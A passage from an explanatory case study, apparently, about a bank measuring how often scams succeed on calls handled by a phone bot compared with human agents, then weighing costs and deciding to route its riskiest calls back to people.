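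The head of fraud prevention, whose bonus doesn't depend on the saving, has the authority to act. A random 10% of callers stay with human agents, which keeps two of the original 20 agents in the job. Eight others move to different departments, work one day a month on the phones and agree to return at two weeks' notice.

The bank tracks six months of calls, then waits three more months for reports of fraud. Scams succeed in 40 of the 10,000 calls handled by staff (0.40%) and 585 of the 90,000 handled by the bot (0.65%). The difference is 0.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.38, so the bank must act.

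It then stages 100 calls in which an actor plays a coached customer. Agents stop 60 of the payments and the bot stops 35. With an instruction to listen for coaching and permission to hold a payment until someone rings back, the bot stops 50. It also holds 2% of honest payments, and each ring-back costs $10. The records show that four-fifths of the additional scams came from the riskiest fifth of requests, which the bank can identify from the amount and the customer's history before the call begins. On these figures, the yearly costs would be:

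| Option | Running the service | Successful scams | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People take every call | $1.00m | 800 | $2.40m | $3.40m |
| Bot as launched | $0.20m | 1,300 | $3.90m | $4.10m |
| Bot with the instruction and permission | $0.24m | 1,000 | $3.00m | $3.24m |
| People take the riskiest fifth, bot as launched takes the rest | $0.36m | 900 | $2.70m | $3.06m |
| Both changes | $0.39m | 840 | $2.52m | $2.91m |

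The bank makes both changes. Even at the low end of the interval, sending the riskiest fifth of calls to people would prevent about $560,000 of losses at a cost of $160,000. Including the random 10%, people now take 56,000 calls a year, so four of the eight reserve agents return.

Restoring the whole role would prevent another 40 scams a year for about $608,000, or $15,200 each. The bank decides against it, but tells customers that a bot handles most transfers, publishes both scam rates, and lets anyone choose a person. Another bank might reasonably pay $15,200 to prevent a scam, since the $3,000 figure doesn't include the victim's distress.

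Nine months later the rates are 0.44% under the new arrangement and 0.41% with people. The bank now saves about $3 a call, so its threshold has fallen to 0.10 points. The estimated gap of 0.03 points is below that, so the bank keeps the arrangement. But the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.16, so the gap could still be above the threshold, and the bank continues the comparison for another year. Because the original fault was found late, about 340 more scams succeeded over the first nine months than if people had taken the bot's calls. Staging 100 calls before launch would probably have revealed the fault.
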